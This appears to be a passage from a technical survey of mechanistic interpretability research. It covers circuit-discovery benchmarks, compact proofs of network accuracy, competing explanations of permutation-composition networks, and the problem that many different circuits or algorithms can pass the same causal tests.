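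They attribute the reversals to the replaced signals, which give the remaining components unfamiliar inputs. To test this, they restored some of the full model's own signals in 100 of the reversals. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, including on prompts they had not used to choose the signals. But they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each case, which gave a close ranking many chances to flip. The result therefore shows that a circuit's surroundings can determine which circuit ranks higher, but not that they explain most reversals.

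### Networks with known circuits

In an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct circuit for certain, so a proposed circuit can't be checked against it. One way around this is to use Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. A proposed circuit can then be compared with the program.

Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit can still depend on the type of ablation. They studied a Tracr network that reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it. An earlier comparison had found circuits by resampling but scored them against the circuit defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for finding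 and scoring circuits, all three methods in the comparison recovered the circuit perfectly.

Tracr networks are also unlike trained ones, since most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to contain a chosen circuit. During training, they made the same interchange intervention in a program and in the network, and penalised any difference in the results. They also swapped activations in components with no assigned role, and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those components took over part of the computation. InterpBench contains 86 of these networks.

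Even a planted circuit can fail a standard test. In Gupta and colleagues' main 16 networks, replacing any one component outside the circuit with its mean had almost no effect, but after replacing all of them together, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 percent. They suggest that so many replacements push the activations outside their normal range. While training 69 networks added later, they changed random groups of components outside the circuit to stop these components from acting as backups for each other.

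Several teams have used planted circuits to compare methods for finding circuits automatically:

- **ACDC** works backwards from the output, removing connections whose loss barely changes the result.
- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once.
- **EAP-IG** uses integrated gradients, as LIB does, which makes the estimates more accurate.
- **Edge subnetwork probing** learns which connections it can switch off.
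- **CircuitLasso**, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, makes no interventions and uses regression to predict each component's activations from a few earlier ones.

The table shows three kinds of score. On a single planted network, Mueller and colleagues measured the chance that a method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. Yin and colleagues counted missing and extra connections, averaged over 17 networks. Geng and colleagues measured how often the circuits gave the same answers as the full network, averaged here over ten InterpBench tasks.

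| Method | Ranking (Mueller and colleagues) | Wrong connections (Yin and colleagues) | Same answers (Geng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | – | 97.9% |
| EAP | 0.73–0.78 | 3.61 | 86.7% |
| EAP-IG | 0.71–0.81 | 2.98 | 99.9% |
| Edge subnetwork probing | – | – | 98.2% |
| CircuitLasso | – | 2.84–3.16 | – |
| The planted circuit | 1 | 0 | 99.0% |

EAP-IG does well on all three, but its circuits match the full network's answers slightly more often than the planted circuits do. A circuit can therefore pass this test without being the right one. In Yin and colleagues' results, most of the methods' errors were missed connections.

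Ranking connections by replacing each one and measuring the exact effect scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is slow, so they had to use fewer examples, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several. In a 2025 competition based on their benchmark, *MIB*, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

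These scores may not carry over to ordinary networks if planted circuits are unlike learned ones. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks' weights had nearly the same distribution as those of normally trained networks, while Tracr's were very different. But they also found that their networks had unusually small gradients, which may disadvantage methods that rely on gradients.

On the name-completion task, Gupta and colleagues found that resampling a typical component of the planted circuit changed the answer 99 percent of the time. For components of the published circuit in GPT-2 small, the average was 2.8 percent. Part of this gap is due to size, because each step of the planted circuit occupies a whole layer. But they also suspect that GPT-2's circuit is more spread out or has more backups, which would make it harder to find and test.

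Each InterpBench network also has only one task and too few features to need superposition. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't be reliable on large ones. That seems reasonable for most methods, though a gradient-based method might fail only because the gradients in these networks are small. Success on InterpBench is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on larger networks, since they pose problems that these networks don't.

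### Simplified networks on new data

A proposed circuit can also pass every test on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. Most tasks, unlike modular addition, have too many possible inputs to test them all.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". The second layer finds the most recent unclosed bracket using attention scores computed from vectors of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues used singular value decomposition to reduce these vectors to their few strongest directions, a common first step in interpreting a network.

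The simplified network with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets that had appeared in training, even when the bracket types differed. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. On deeper nesting, the original got about 75 percent right. A simplified network with eight directions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

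The strongest directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which often suffice for familiar cases. The network relies on finer distinctions for unfamiliar cases, but these distinctions may vary too little in the training data for the simplification to keep them.

Simplifying a network can also make it look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues changed the second layer so that it gave all its attention to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone studying only the simplified version would have missed some of the original's mistakes.

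Similar gaps appeared in four-layer transformers trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplified attention heads matched the original less well on other programming languages than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function, where simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75 percent for Java and to as little as 61 percent for other languages. But there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

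Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. An explanation of a whole circuit simplifies many at once, so its errors on new data could be larger.

### A circuit for applying rules to new symbols

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) applies several of these tests to a small transformer that learns rules from its input. A typical problem gives the colours A = red, B = blue and D = pink, and the example "B S D = pink blue pink". S therefore means "second colour, first colour, second colour", so the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The transformer solved 94 percent of problems with new combinations of rules and colours.

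Tang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output and described a circuit of six attention heads. Some heads label each colour in the example by the position of its symbol, so "pink blue pink" becomes "third, first, third" (S is second). Others label the colours in the question the same way, red as first and blue as third. The last head looks up the colour whose label matches the next position in the rule.

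To find which heads supply the labels for the question, the researchers replaced all but one of the encoder's heads with their averages and checked whether the last head still attended to the right colour. This didn't work for the rule's labels, because two heads each supply part of the information. For those labels, the researchers removed heads one at a time and looked for the largest drop in accuracy.

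The explanation was then tested by swapping the position labels of A and B inside the network. If it is right, the network should select red instead of blue when it searches for the third symbol. The last head's attention did move to the swapped colour, while shuffling the labels at random had no such systematic effect.

The swap changed the final answers less, lowering accuracy from 94 to 76 percent. Tang and colleagues attribute this to other heads that do similar jobs, and removing any single head from the network did little harm. The experiment is good evidence that the six heads work as described, but they are only part of how the network produces its answers.

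The researchers found a similar circuit in a second transformer with more layers, fewer heads per layer and longer problems. When they wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", the network's accuracy fell to chance, because the circuit depends on the rule's symbol always coming second.

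## Can an explanation of a small network be proved?

Interventions test a circuit on chosen inputs, and errors in the explanation can cancel out when the results are averaged. A proof has to cover every input and assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, not the explanation itself, and use the explanation to shorten the proof.

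Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but it takes the most computation. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. A good explanation should allow a higher bound for the same computation, so the researchers judge it by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these as measures of an explanation's simplicity and accuracy.

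Each proof has two parts. People write a general argument that a calculation on the network's weights never gives a result above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A computer then runs that calculation on a particular network. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

### Picking the largest of four numbers

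Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, a residual stream of 32 numbers and no neurons. On average, the networks get 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 12, 47, 30 and 20, the 47 gets over a billion times as much attention as the 30, so the network outputs 47. If the input contains both 47 and 46, the ratio between them is only 3.4, and the output depends on finer details.

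Copying works because each number raises its own logit more than any other logit. This fails for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 percent of inputs. The order of the numbers and the direct path around the head hardly matter.

### Shorter proofs

The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 47, the last is 20 and the other two are 12 and 30. Whether 47 scores higher than a particular wrong answer depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number. If 47 and 20 together contribute 5, 12 contributes −1 and 30 contributes −2, the total is 2. Replacing the 30 with a second 12 gives 3, and replacing the 12 with a second 30 gives 1. The original total is the average of these two, so if the network gets both simpler inputs right, it must get the original right.

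The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, allowing for the worst order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of symbols.

Their subcubic proofs also use the fact that attention gives more weight to larger numbers. If every other number is far enough below the largest, their exact values matter little, so the proof groups them together and assumes the worst case among them. If another number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the input as wrong. This happens for about 6.9 percent of inputs in the network the researchers studied most closely.

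They tried 102 proof strategies in all. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without the averaging step below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, with the cheapest bound on attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The difference in computation grows with input length. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88 percent accuracy on average.

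Shorter proofs generally give looser bounds, even though they use more of the explanation, because every simplification discards some detail. To separate the quality of an explanation from the length of the proof, the researchers applied the same type of proof to different networks. Some of the subcubic proofs assume that attention scores depend on a single direction, which tracks the size of each number. The bounds were tighter for networks that fit this assumption more closely.

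### One bounding step

The averaging step in the table shows how a small change in the algebra can rescue a bound. Suppose the correct answer's lead over a wrong one is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where x, y and z describe the input and the wrong answer, and each can be 1 or 2:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f when x = 1 | 10 | 0 |
| f when x = 2 | 12 | 1 |
| g when z = 1 | −8 | 2 |
| g when z = 2 | −6 | 5 |

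Checking all eight combinations shows that the lead is never below 2, so the correct answer always scores highest. With 64 values for each variable, there would be 262,144 combinations, so a short proof could not check them all.

The shortcut of adding the smallest f to the smallest g gives 0 − 8 = −8, which proves nothing because the two minimums use different values of y and can't occur together.

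Gross and colleagues instead split f into its average over x and what remains. The averages are 11 for y = 1 and 0.5 for y = 2. Adding g to these gives a minimum of 2.5, since 11 − 8 = 3 and 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Since f is never more than 1 below its average, the lead is at least 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. This is less than the true minimum of 2 but enough to prove that the correct answer wins. The calculation still doesn't require checking x and z together.

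This works well when f varies much more with y than with x. The explanation shows which parts of the network vary little with x, and so where the step will help.

### How small errors grow

The score that determines attention comes from a product of four matrices. Each contains some clear structure and a remainder that looks like noise. After separating out the structure, the researchers had to limit how much the product of the four remainders could change the comparison between two numbers. In one network, they got very different limits depending on how much they multiplied out:

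| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and check the entries | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest row by row | 7.94 |
| Multiply all four and use the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 |
| Bound row by row without multiplying any | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four | 2,732 |

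Each step up in size raises a number's score by about 7, so the true error is about a quarter of a step. A limit of 97 is about 14 steps, so the proof can rely on attention only when the largest number is much larger than the others. A limit of 2,732 is about 390 steps, far more than the 63 steps the numbers span.

The limits grow because each matrix can stretch some direction by its largest singular value, and a proof that doesn't compute the product of the matrices must allow for these directions lining up. In the trained network they mostly don't line up, but the researchers know of no short reason why, other than the result of the multiplication. Switching from the row-by-row method that multiplies some matrices to the one that multiplies none lowered the proved accuracy for this network from 64 to 29 percent.

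Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless noise" and consider it a key obstacle to short proofs. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical errors instead of worst-case guarantees.

### Neurons as rectangles

Explanations of networks with neurons are harder to prove, because a ReLU can't be multiplied into the matrices around it. Yip and colleagues studied this problem in transformers that add modulo 59 with the pizza algorithm, in which each group of neurons approximates an integral. They aimed to bound the error of this approximation without running the neurons on every pair of inputs.

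Each neuron has a starting angle φᵢ and an output angle ψᵢ close to 2φᵢ, and corresponds to one rectangle in this approximation. The neuron's weights determine the rectangle's width. The rectangle's height, apart from a factor shared by the whole group, is the value at φᵢ of a curve that depends on the inputs and the proposed answer.

The proof splits the ReLU into two halves, x/2 and |x|/2. The first half is linear and its integral is zero, so the bound concerns the second. For that half, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, whatever the inputs. The error is therefore at most

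2 × Σᵢ ∫ |φ − φᵢ| dφ + Σᵢ wᵢ |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|

where each integral runs across one neuron's rectangle and wᵢ is its width. The second sum allows for output angles that are not exactly double the input angles. If a rectangle is 0.06 wide and φᵢ is at its centre, the curve is at most 0.06 higher or lower at the edges, and the error in area is at most 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018.

This formula does not depend on the numbers being added, so one calculation covers every pair. Treating the neuron layer as a table means running 512 neurons on all 3,481 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the modulus. The work needed to compute the error bound grows only with the number of neurons plus the modulus.

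In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bound on the error was between 48 and 70 percent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. A bound below 100 percent is better than assuming the integral is zero. The bound is much looser than the actual error of 3 to 5 percent because it adds up every rectangle's largest possible error. In the network, some rectangles are too large and others too small, so their errors partly cancel. The researchers don't know how to account for this cancellation without much computation.

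They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Most of the frequency groups in these networks closely approximated the integral, and for those groups the median bound was 47 percent of the integral's size. The other 51 networks fit the account less well, though in 27 of them fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies.

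The integral also leaves out part of what the neurons do. It predicts logits like those of the pizza algorithm, but the pizza formula explained only 86 percent of the variation in the main network's logits, while the clock formula explained 98 percent. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave strengthens the correct answer for the pairs on which the pizza algorithm is weak.

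Their bound ignores this wave and some other small terms, such as the direct path around the neurons. It therefore limits the error in one step of the explanation but, unlike Gross and colleagues' bounds, doesn't guarantee the network's accuracy.

### What does a bound establish?

A lower bound on accuracy is a guarantee about the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Gross and colleagues' bounds give all 16.8 million inputs equal weight, though the same proofs could use different weights. The bounds also assume exact arithmetic, and the researchers left rounding errors for later work. Yip and colleagues' addition networks have only 3,481 possible inputs, so it is easy to check every case, and a short proof would be useful mainly as a test of the explanation.

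A proved bound is indirect evidence about the mechanism, because checking every input gives the best bound without any explanation. But a short proof can skip cases only if the weights have the structure it relies on, so a high bound from a short proof is good evidence that this structure exists. The proof also replaces each unexplained part with its worst possible value, so errors can't cancel by luck as they can in causal scrubbing.

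A low bound is harder to interpret. The averaging step raised the proved accuracy from 35 to 70 percent, mostly through better algebra, so a low bound may reflect clumsy mathematics as much as a poor explanation. It can also point to a gap in understanding. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to check copying with little computation, and they don't know how the network copies 64 different numbers through a stream with only 32 dimensions. All their proofs multiply the copying matrices in full, which is partly why the subcubic proofs take about the same amount of computation.

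### Automating the proofs

People had to write each of these arguments by hand, and Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labour-intensive. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a more general method based on crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use one list of features to describe all of a network's layers. It also notes that in networks trained on group operations, such as composing permutations, a more detailed explanation had given a tighter bound for the same length of proof.

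The recipe bounds the error one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a change. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. On a language model with 33 million weights, the recipe gave useful bounds within single layers of neurons but none for the whole model.

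Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The recipe approximates each neuron using only its strongest feature, which on average supplied 30 percent of the total input from features. Training the crosscoder to reduce the other features' contributions raised that share to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy in the reconstructed activations. The approximation is better, but not yet good enough for a proof about the full model.

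Other researchers use neural-network verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's outputs over a continuous range of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply them to circuits in image classifiers. Their method joins the network and a proposed circuit into one network with a shared input, then proves that the two outputs stay close for every image within a small distance of the chosen images. A circuit selected only by testing sample images could stop matching the network when the input changes slightly. The proof only shows that the circuit agrees with the network, so a certified circuit can still make all of the network's mistakes.

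In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a verifier to prove an upper limit on the difference between a language model's layers and the sparse autoencoders or transcoders that researchers study in their place. In GPT-2, this limit grew in later layers. The largest error that Ladner and Althoff could find by searching also grew, so loose bounds don't fully explain the increase. Training a sparse autoencoder with the verifier's limit as part of the loss reduced that limit by about 90 percent. But verifiers can't yet follow a range of inputs through the whole model, so these guarantees apply to one layer at a time.

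## Can different circuit accounts of one network all pass their tests?

Two teams studied networks of the same design, trained to compose permutations, and described different algorithms, each supported by experiments. A third team then found that both had described real properties of single neurons but missed how the neurons work together.

### Permutations, matrices and cosets

A permutation rearranges a set of objects. Three cups in a row have six permutations. One leaves every cup in place, three swap two cups, and two move all three. Suppose y swaps the cups in positions 2 and 3, and x then swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2. The combined permutation, xy, moves the cup in position 1 to 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. Order matters, because doing x first would move the cup in position 1 to 3 instead.

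These six permutations form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. Bracketing makes no difference to the result, one element changes nothing when combined with another, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113.

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of the two elements combined. If the three positions are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation rotates or reflects the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes that movement. A simpler representation is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. Both are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller representations.

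A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the two of the six permutations that leave the cup in position 3 where it is form a subgroup. One does nothing, and the other swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2. Following each member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. Following these two with a swap of positions 1 and 3, for instance, gives the two permutations that move the cup in position 3 to position 1. The six permutations divide into three such cosets, one for each position where that cup can end up.

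### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, mainly studied a network that composes permutations of five objects. There are 120 of these, so the network has 14,400 possible inputs. It has a separate embedding for each of the two permutations and one layer of 128 ReLU neurons. They proposed that it works in three steps:

1. The embeddings look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of a representation ρ.
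2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(xy).
3. The output weights score each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹.

The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when z is the right answer. For three cups and the triangle representation, the trace is 2 for the right answer, 0 for three wrong answers and −1 for the other two. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

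Their main network used two representations, the sign and the four-dimensional standard representation. The traces of these two explained 85 percent of the variation in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70 percent. The neurons fell into separate groups, with 7 for the sign, 119 for the standard representation and 2 that were always off. Removing the standard representation's ρ(xy) from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 that uniform guessing would give. Removing the parts that depend on x or y alone made no difference.

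The set of representations varied across 50 networks with different random starts, although the algorithm seemed to be the same. But Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLUs multiply two matrices, and ρ(xy) accounted for only 11 percent of the variation in the standard neurons.

### Checking where each object goes

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same design on permutations of five and six objects. They concluded that the networks check which cosets the answer belongs to.

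With three cups, one such check is whether xy moves the cup in position 1 to position 3. First y moves this cup to some position k. Then x moves the cup in some position m to position 3. The answer is yes exactly when k = m.

A neuron can test whether k and m match by giving positions 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2, then subtracting the value of k from the value of m. A match gives zero. In the earlier example, y leaves the cup in position 1, so k is 1, and x leaves position 3 alone, so m is 3. The difference is −2 − 2 = −4, which the ReLU turns into zero, the same output as for a match. A second neuron with the signs reversed outputs 4 and so detects the mismatch.

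When either neuron fires, its output weights lower the logit of every answer that moves the cup in position 1 to position 3, relative to the other answers. The right answer passes every check, but any wrong answer moves at least one cup to the wrong place and so fails at least one check.

Stander and colleagues noticed this pattern when they saw that neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values. They searched all 156 subgroups of the five-object group for the one whose cosets best matched each neuron. Removing the neurons that matched no subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks, and the other two still scored at least 98 percent. They then made changes for which their account predicts a particular result:

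| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

Reversing both signs is harmless because matching values still cancel. The absolute value helps because one neuron can then detect every mismatch. Swapping the embeddings is a weak test because the order of two permutations matters whichever algorithm the network uses.

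Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers. They argue that the logits resemble traces because the network counts the cosets that xy and z share. With three cups, the counts are always 1 higher than the traces. The right answer puts all three cups where xy puts them, three wrong answers match xy on one cup, and two match it on none. These counts of 3, 1 and 0 correspond to traces of 2, 0 and −1. A close match between logits and traces therefore can't show which method produced the logits.

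### An account that combines the two

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that connects matrices with cosets. They call a finite set of vectors a ρ-set if the matrices of a representation permute it, as the triangle's matrices permute its three corners.

Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, b and b′, and a direction a that is the same for the whole circuit. Its activation is

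ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

and its output weight for answer z is −bᵀρ(z)b′. For the triangle, the first term is the position along a of the corner that x moves to b. The second is the position along a of the corner to which y moves b′. The difference is zero if xy moves b′ to b, so this is the coset check again. The values 2, 0 and −2 are the horizontal positions of the corners of a triangle with corner 2 at the top. The network doesn't need to calculate the full matrix ρ(xy) to make this comparison.

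A complete circuit has a neuron, or several that act as one, for every pair of vectors. With three cups and these values, the nine neurons together give the right answer a score of 4, two wrong answers a score of 1 each, and the other three −2 each. These six scores are the same for every pair of inputs, although the answers that receive them change. They are similar but not identical to the traces, with a correlation of 0.89.

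According to Wu and colleagues, the earlier teams each identified one property of the individual neurons. A neuron's weights come from a ρ-set exactly when they use a single representation and are constant on cosets. Both teams missed how the neurons fit together. The neurons share the direction a and cover every pair of vectors, so together they treat all inputs alike.

This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one of the two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set for the more common one has 5 vectors, so a circuit needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 vectors, so a circuit needs 100.

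Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the ρ-set account exactly. One run is enough to find its margin, because the idealised network treats all inputs alike. The program then calculates a bound on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.

For 100 networks trained on five objects, the proved lower bound on accuracy averaged 50.4 percent, but it was at least 95 percent for 45 networks and close to zero for about half. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every input. A similar proof based on cosets gave a bound of zero for every network.

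On inspection, 45 of the networks did not fit the ρ-set account. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and these networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors were missing. The average bound for the remaining 55 networks was 91.7 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks, even though all 100 have the properties that the two earlier teams reported.

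The zero bounds for cosets are weaker evidence, because Wu and colleagues had to make worst-case assumptions about everything the coset account leaves unspecified, and they say some of these may have been too harsh. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. The ρ-set account also predicts the most surprising of these results, that the loss falls when ReLU is replaced with the absolute value. With three cups, this replacement doubles every score, which would lower the loss.

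Later theory supports part of this account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, for any finite group, neurons that square their input each settle on one irreducible representation when the network's outputs are small. The proof also gives the rank-one weights that Wu and colleagues observed. But it doesn't establish that neurons share a finite set of vectors, so it explains the representations better than it explains the cosets. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer networks starting from very small weights learn the representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded.

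### Every explanation of a tiny network

The permutation accounts were largely compatible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicting explanations. They used XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

Their example network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, so it is small enough to search exhaustively. They first tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

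They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs. Both algorithms had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

The problem got worse in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement. These figures exclude networks with no valid explanation, and the circuit counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits.

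Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations. Méloux and colleagues, who also varied how low the loss had to be before training stopped, conclude that training may remove some of the alternatives but is unlikely to solve the problem.

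They found the same thing in part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which are about as small as the XOR networks, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR is an extreme case, however. Apart from noise, it has only four inputs, so two very different explanations can easily agree on all of them. The count of circuits also treats two circuits as different if one merely has an extra, harmless connection, so the 45,543 interpretations are not all unrelated theories. But however researchers count circuits, it is a problem that two different algorithms can pass the same causal test.

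Larger networks can have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with network size that some of them must produce nearly the same output.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for where a network stores a variable by rotating the activations, swapping some of the new coordinates and rotating back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible function can replace the rotation, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that solves it.

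Suppose a researcher claims that a network adds two-digit numbers by first computing a carry. If every pair of numbers produces different activations, a complicated enough function can identify the pair from them, compute the carry and put it in a separate coordinate. The researcher then replaces that coordinate with the carry from another pair. The inverse function can map the result to activations that make the network give the answer the claimed algorithm would give. The claim passes the test even if the network never computes a carry, because the function computes it.

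The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for most networks, though the second and third can fail. The theorem covers only interventions whose values come from running the network on other inputs, which is the kind researchers normally use. It also proves only that a suitable function exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data.

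In their experiments, the researchers often could match a network to an algorithm when the function linking the two was powerful enough. They trained invertible networks to act as this function and tested them on a small network that compares two pairs of inputs and reports whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. When the function was limited to rotations, the match to the expected algorithm got much worse in the third layer. With the invertible networks, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and even an untrained network scored over 80 percent. Another algorithm stayed near 50 percent, which the researchers attribute to their function being too small.

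They also used the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Their functions matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with a score of 100 percent, but the match failed when the test sentences contained names that the functions had not been trained on.

### Ways to choose between explanations

Choosing the simplest explanation would help, but it does not always leave only one. Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out an explanation of their networks, and they question whether using one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation that describes a completely different algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' functions are less appealing by this standard because some have eight layers, but researchers have not agreed on how to weigh complexity against accuracy. They had the same unresolved argument about probes, small models that read information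 from a network's activations. In the permutation networks, the ρ-set account is better than its two rivals because it is more detailed.

Restricting the functions to rotations rules out Sutter and colleagues' most extreme cases. In a language model with 410 million weights, the score with rotations roughly followed the model's own progress on the name task, while an eight-layer function scored almost perfectly from the start. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so part of their score may come from the rotations rather than the model. Rotations may also be too limited for some networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, though it reports no known case in a pretrained language model.

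*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues that researchers can't avoid some restriction.

As that 2026 paper explains, without restrictions any circuit with unnecessary parts would count as equivalent to any other. But restrictions don't settle the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues already required each logic gate to have its own neurons and both algorithms still passed.

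Testing on new inputs is an easy way to catch functions that have memorised their answers, as happened with the unfamiliar names. It does not help with XOR, which has no new inputs, or with the permutation networks, where researchers can already check all 14,400 pairs.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest testing an explanation at several levels of description and requiring a justification for whatever it leaves out. A similar approach resolved the permutation dispute. Single neurons fitted both earlier accounts, and the differences appeared only when Wu and colleagues examined how the neurons combine. The level can also matter in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits looked up to 85 percentage points more accurate when the test kept every connection leaving a selected component, instead of only the selected connections. Nobody has shown that testing at more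 levels would leave a single explanation of XOR.

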